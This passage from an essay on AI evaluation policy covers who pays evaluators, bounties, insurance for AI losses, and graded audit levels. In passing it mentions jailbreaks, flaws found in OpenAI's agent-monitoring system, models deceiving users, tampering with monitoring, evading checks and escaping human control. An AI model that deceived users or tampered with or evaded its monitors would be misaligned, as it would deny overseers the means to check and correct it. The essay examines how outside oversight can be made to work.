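Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for the two most demanding of their four levels of audit. The cost seems manageable. They estimate that an evaluation lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. Four a year for each of six developers would come to at least $24 million, and METR alone raised almost three times that in six months. SEAL, the crypto security nonprofit, struggled to find $370,000 for three public projects, so AI evaluation is starting with much better funding.

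Changing who pays evaluators may not fix the main problem. METR takes no fees, yet Anthropic still decides what METR's staff can see and which facts they can publish. A fund financed by developers could also come under pressure from them, and evaluators would have a reason to please whoever ran it. Third-party payment would help most with commercial firms such as Accenture. A legal right of access would probably do more to increase METR's independence.

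#### Bounties

Bounties suit flaws that a researcher can demonstrate and a company can repair. Researchers can often demonstrate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and weaknesses in the software that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks.

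Many of the worst problems in AI models are harder to prove and fix than a bug in a smart contract. A model might deceive its users once in 10,000 conversations. Judges would have to decide whether a strange answer showed a real tendency or an accident, and developers would have no faulty line of code to correct. Proving that a model can help build a biological weapon could require producing instructions that nobody should have. Outside researchers can't use a company's internal models, so they can't earn bounties for finding problems in them.

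Some of these problems disappear if the bounty pays for better tests instead of discovered flaws. METR offered such a bounty in December 2023 for difficult tasks that could measure what AI agents can do. For their highest level of audit, Brundage and colleagues suggest another variation, rewarding whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power or theft.

#### Cover for losses

An insurer that pays for disasters has good reason to want an honest evaluation, and it could choose the evaluator itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle insurers' questions about excluding AI risks, and require AI companies with government contracts to have explicit cover for those risks.

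But frontier AI has fewer companies to share the risk than Sherlock had protocols. Suppose six developers each bought $1 billion of cover at 1% a year. They would pay $60 million a year in total, so one full claim would use up almost 17 years of premiums. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model at $1 billion of damage, and a real catastrophe could cost far more. The developers also use similar methods, so the same failure could hit several of them in a short time.

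Evaluators could not fill the gap, since METR's $71 million would cover 7% of a $1 billion loss, and a rule making it liable for the rest would probably end its work. Insurance is more practical for ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. Claims for these failures could also give insurers a record of which evaluations predicted them.

#### Graded assurance

"Independently evaluated" can describe anything from a week with a public model to months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

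| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months testing one system, with limited internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and secret systems |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
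| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The January 2026 paper describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. According to the paper, AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 was feasible later that year, but the top two levels would need new technology and might not be ready until 2027. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn resembled AAL-2 in length and access, but not in breadth.

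Cotra, who works for METR but was giving a personal opinion, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established rules. AI developers rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor with unlimited access could still lack a reliable test. If so, the higher levels would reflect how thoroughly the auditor looked, but readers might take them as a measure of the model's safety.

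A marketing department would have reason to encourage that mistake. "AAL-3" looks like a high score, just as CertiK's "Top 10%" badge did, but auditors working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The level would be much harder to misuse if auditors let companies cite it only in a sentence that also gives the audit's conclusion and the failures the audit could have missed.
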